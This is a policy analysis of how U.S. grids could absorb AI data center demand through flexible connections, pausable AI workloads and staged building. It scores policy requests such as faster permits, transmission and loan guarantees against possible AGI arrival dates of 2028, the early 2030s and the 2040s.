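A grid needs enough power plants for its busiest hour, so it has capacity to spare for most of the year. Under a flexible connection, a data center can use this spare capacity if it agrees to draw less power when the grid is short.

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), estimated how much new demand 22 large American grids could take if the new customers sometimes used less power. The study added a constant amount to demand in every hour from 2016 to 2024. Whenever the total rose above the season's highest past demand, it assumed the new customers would cut their use by the difference.

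| Share of yearly use given up | New demand | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

In 88% of those hours, the new customers could keep at least half of their power. But Norris and colleagues left out transmission limits, and they warn that their study is only a first estimate.

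*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) tested the idea with a more detailed model of 16 regions. It found that 50 GW of data centers could connect while giving up less than 0.1% of their yearly power use, with cuts in at most 20 hours a year in any region. But in 14 of the regions, the data centers would have to give up more than 90% of their power for at least one hour. With 100 GW, cuts would affect 146 hours a year on average.

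Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia launched the AI Energy Management Alliance in September 2026 to promote flexible connections (Parker 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*). The alliance claims these connections could make room for about 100 GW. Johnson and colleagues think that is about twice what is practical, even if companies build where the grid has the most room. Companies have announced about 13 GW of data centers in the region that includes Virginia, but the region would get less than 4 GW in the best arrangement. With no new power plants, data centers there would face power cuts in more than 550 hours a year, and old coal plants would run more.

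Johnson and colleagues describe their estimates as upper limits, mainly because they too leave out local transmission. But they also count no spare power plants beyond the reserve each region needed in 2024, which lowers the estimates.

Even a total shutdown can cost far less than waiting for a full connection. A 1 GW data center with $11 billion of yearly revenue would lose about $25 million by closing for 20 hours, and $11 billion by opening a year late. A company that won't shut down can buy batteries or generators for those hours. A study by Princeton University and two software firms that work on flexible connections found that a 500 MW data center with its own power for peak hours could connect three to five years sooner, according to Canary Media.

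The savings on power plants are smaller. According to Utility Dive, the same study found that 1 GW of ordinary data center demand adds $764 million to the cost of supplying the grid, and making 20% of the connection flexible saves $78 million of that. If AGI comes late and the data center closes, a flexible connection also means that other customers do not have to pay for a power plant built to serve it.

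American rules for connecting large customers to the grid are still unsettled. In October 2026 federal regulators rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation, because it intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM has since proposed studying new data centers and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

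### Which AI work can pause

Training can usually pause because developers regularly save the partly trained model and can restart from the saved copy. Large batches of requests can also run later if nobody is waiting for the answers. A chatbot has to reply at once, but a data center in another region may be able to run it.

*Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) assumes, based on industry estimates, that 30% of data center work must run immediately, 50% can be delayed or moved, and 20% can be stopped. In its model of PJM, this flexibility lowers the yearly cost of the power system by about 6% in 2028, mainly because work moves out of northern Virginia. Wu and colleagues found that delaying and moving work let a test network take 34% more data center capacity without new power lines.

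Real tests have been small. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes one in Phoenix, where a cluster of 256 chips cut its power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand and still finished every job within the agreed limits. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), Williams, Colangelo and colleagues tested 96 newer chips in London. That cluster cut its power use by 10% to 40% for two to ten hours, and once by about 30% within 40 seconds. The most important jobs ran at nearly full speed.

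These results come partly from Emerald AI, which makes the control software. The London cluster used 130 kW, so a 1 GW campus would be more than 7,000 times larger. A 40% cut is also far short of the 90% cut that Johnson and colleagues found most regions would sometimes need. A campus devoted to one training run could pause everything, but a company hurrying to finish a model would more likely buy backup power.

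### Building in stages

The owner of the $47 billion campus described earlier could build the $2 billion grid connection at full size but only one of four equal data halls, with its cooling and chips, for about $13 billion. The owner would order the next hall once customers had filled the first, and could leave $34 billion unspent if AGI came late. Building in stages adds costs, because builders have to return to the site and the utility may charge for reserved power that nobody uses yet.

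Movable generators can supply a data center campus while it waits for a grid connection. They would lose value if AGI came late and many companies sold theirs at once, but their owner could at least look for buyers elsewhere.

A transmission line can't be moved, so its usefulness if AGI comes late depends on its route. A line to one remote campus needs that campus to use the power, while a line between two regions can carry cheap power to cities even if the data centers never open. A regulator could ask whether a proposed line would still be worth building with half the expected AI demand. If not, the data center company should pay for it.

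Governments and utilities can also release their support in stages. RMI recommends that regulators first approve power plants for verified demand, and approve more only after developers sign contracts, pay deposits or start construction. Past results can guide these decisions. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* reports that large customers due to join the main Texas grid between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centers there reached only about half the power they had requested. The grid operator now assumes a 180-day delay and counts half of each contracted request.

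Support could instead depend on AI's abilities. For example, a government could prepare more sites once independent tests showed that AI could complete month-long tasks. These tests would give earlier warning than metered electricity use, but they wouldn't show that customers would pay for the AI. They are a reasonable basis for cheap steps such as permits and site studies, but signed contracts and measured demand are a better basis for power plants.

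### The policy requests under three arrival dates

This table scores the main requests by whether they would be worth their cost if AGI and its revenue arrived in 2028, the early 2030s or the 2040s. The scores are judgments based on how long each thing takes to build and who else could use it.

| Request | 2028 | Early 2030s | 2040s | Reversible? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rules yes, finished projects no | Developers, and neighbors if a review misses harm |
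| Transmission | No, too late | Yes | Yes, if others use it | Only before construction | Ratepayers, unless developers pay |
| Federal sites | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mostly, through leases | Mainly developers |
| Loan guarantees | Yes | Factories yes, chips doubtful | Factories partly, chips no | No | Taxpayers |
| Turbine and transformer reserve | Barely | Yes | Transformers yes, turbines partly | Partly, by selling the stock | Taxpayers |
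| 100 GW a year | Partly | Partly | Only if other demand grows | Target yes, plants no | Ratepayers and investors |
| Emergency powers | Yes | Partly | No | Orders yes, lost time no | Other buyers and ratepayers |

**Faster permits** are useful whether AGI comes early or late, because a permit doesn't oblige anyone to build. A quicker process can also help factories and solar farms. But a hurried review could miss pollution or a water shortage, which people nearby would have to live with whenever AGI came.

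New **transmission** lines would not be finished by 2028, so a government certain that AGI will arrive that year should not fund them for AGI. A government unsure of the date has a much better reason to fund them.

**Federal sites** cost the public little if companies lease the land and pay for what they build. The lease should require a deposit for clearing the site, since a bankrupt developer cannot pay to remove its buildings.

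The risk to taxpayers from **loan guarantees** depends on what the loans buy. Suppose the government guarantees a $25 billion loan for chips and the borrower defaults after repaying $10 billion. If the chips then sell for $8 billion, taxpayers lose $7 billion. Guaranteeing a loan for a factory that makes electrical transformers is safer, because utilities need them with or without AI.

**A turbine and transformer reserve** would cost taxpayers little while equipment stayed scarce. But if the government promised manufacturers at least $400 million per gigawatt for turbines and the market price fell to $250 million, it would pay $4 billion for 10 GW of turbines, $1.5 billion more than their market value. Transformers are a better purchase than turbines because utilities could use them to replace equipment after storms.

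**The target of 100 GW a year** adds up to 400 GW from 2027 through 2030, but the power this supplies would depend on the kind of plant. If it were all solar running at 25% of capacity, it would supply 100 GW on average, close to the highest major projection of new data center demand. If it were all gas, it could supply nearly four times as much. Some of the new plants would replace old ones, but a fixed target for gas would still be a large bet on early AGI. A target that the government revised each year would be safer.

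**Emergency powers** are among the few requests that could make a difference by 2028, because they let the government put data centers ahead of other customers for existing equipment. But they don't increase the supply of transformers. If a housing project waits two extra years for one and AGI then comes in 2045, that delay can't be undone. Emergency orders that expire after a few months would limit the damage.

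### The cost of caution if AGI comes early

Hedging can be expensive too. If the chance of demand in the power plant example is 80% instead of 50%, building now gains $1.2 billion on average, while waiting gains only $0.9 billion. The option may also cost more than it appears to, because a rival can take a company's turbines or its place in the connection queue while the company waits. If keeping both raised the option's price from $0.3 billion to $0.75 billion, waiting would gain nothing on average, even with a 50% chance of demand.

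Tying support to observed demand has a similar weakness. A data center without a grid connection uses no grid power, so metered demand is low where the shortage is worst. If AI's need for power triples each year, as Amodei expects, support based on last year's use would cover only a third of what companies need. Regulators could partly correct for this by also counting signed contracts and large deposits.

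Someone who thinks a late start would cost the United States trillions of dollars could reasonably reject staged building, but should still want flexible connections, because they add computing capacity sooner than new power plants and lines can.
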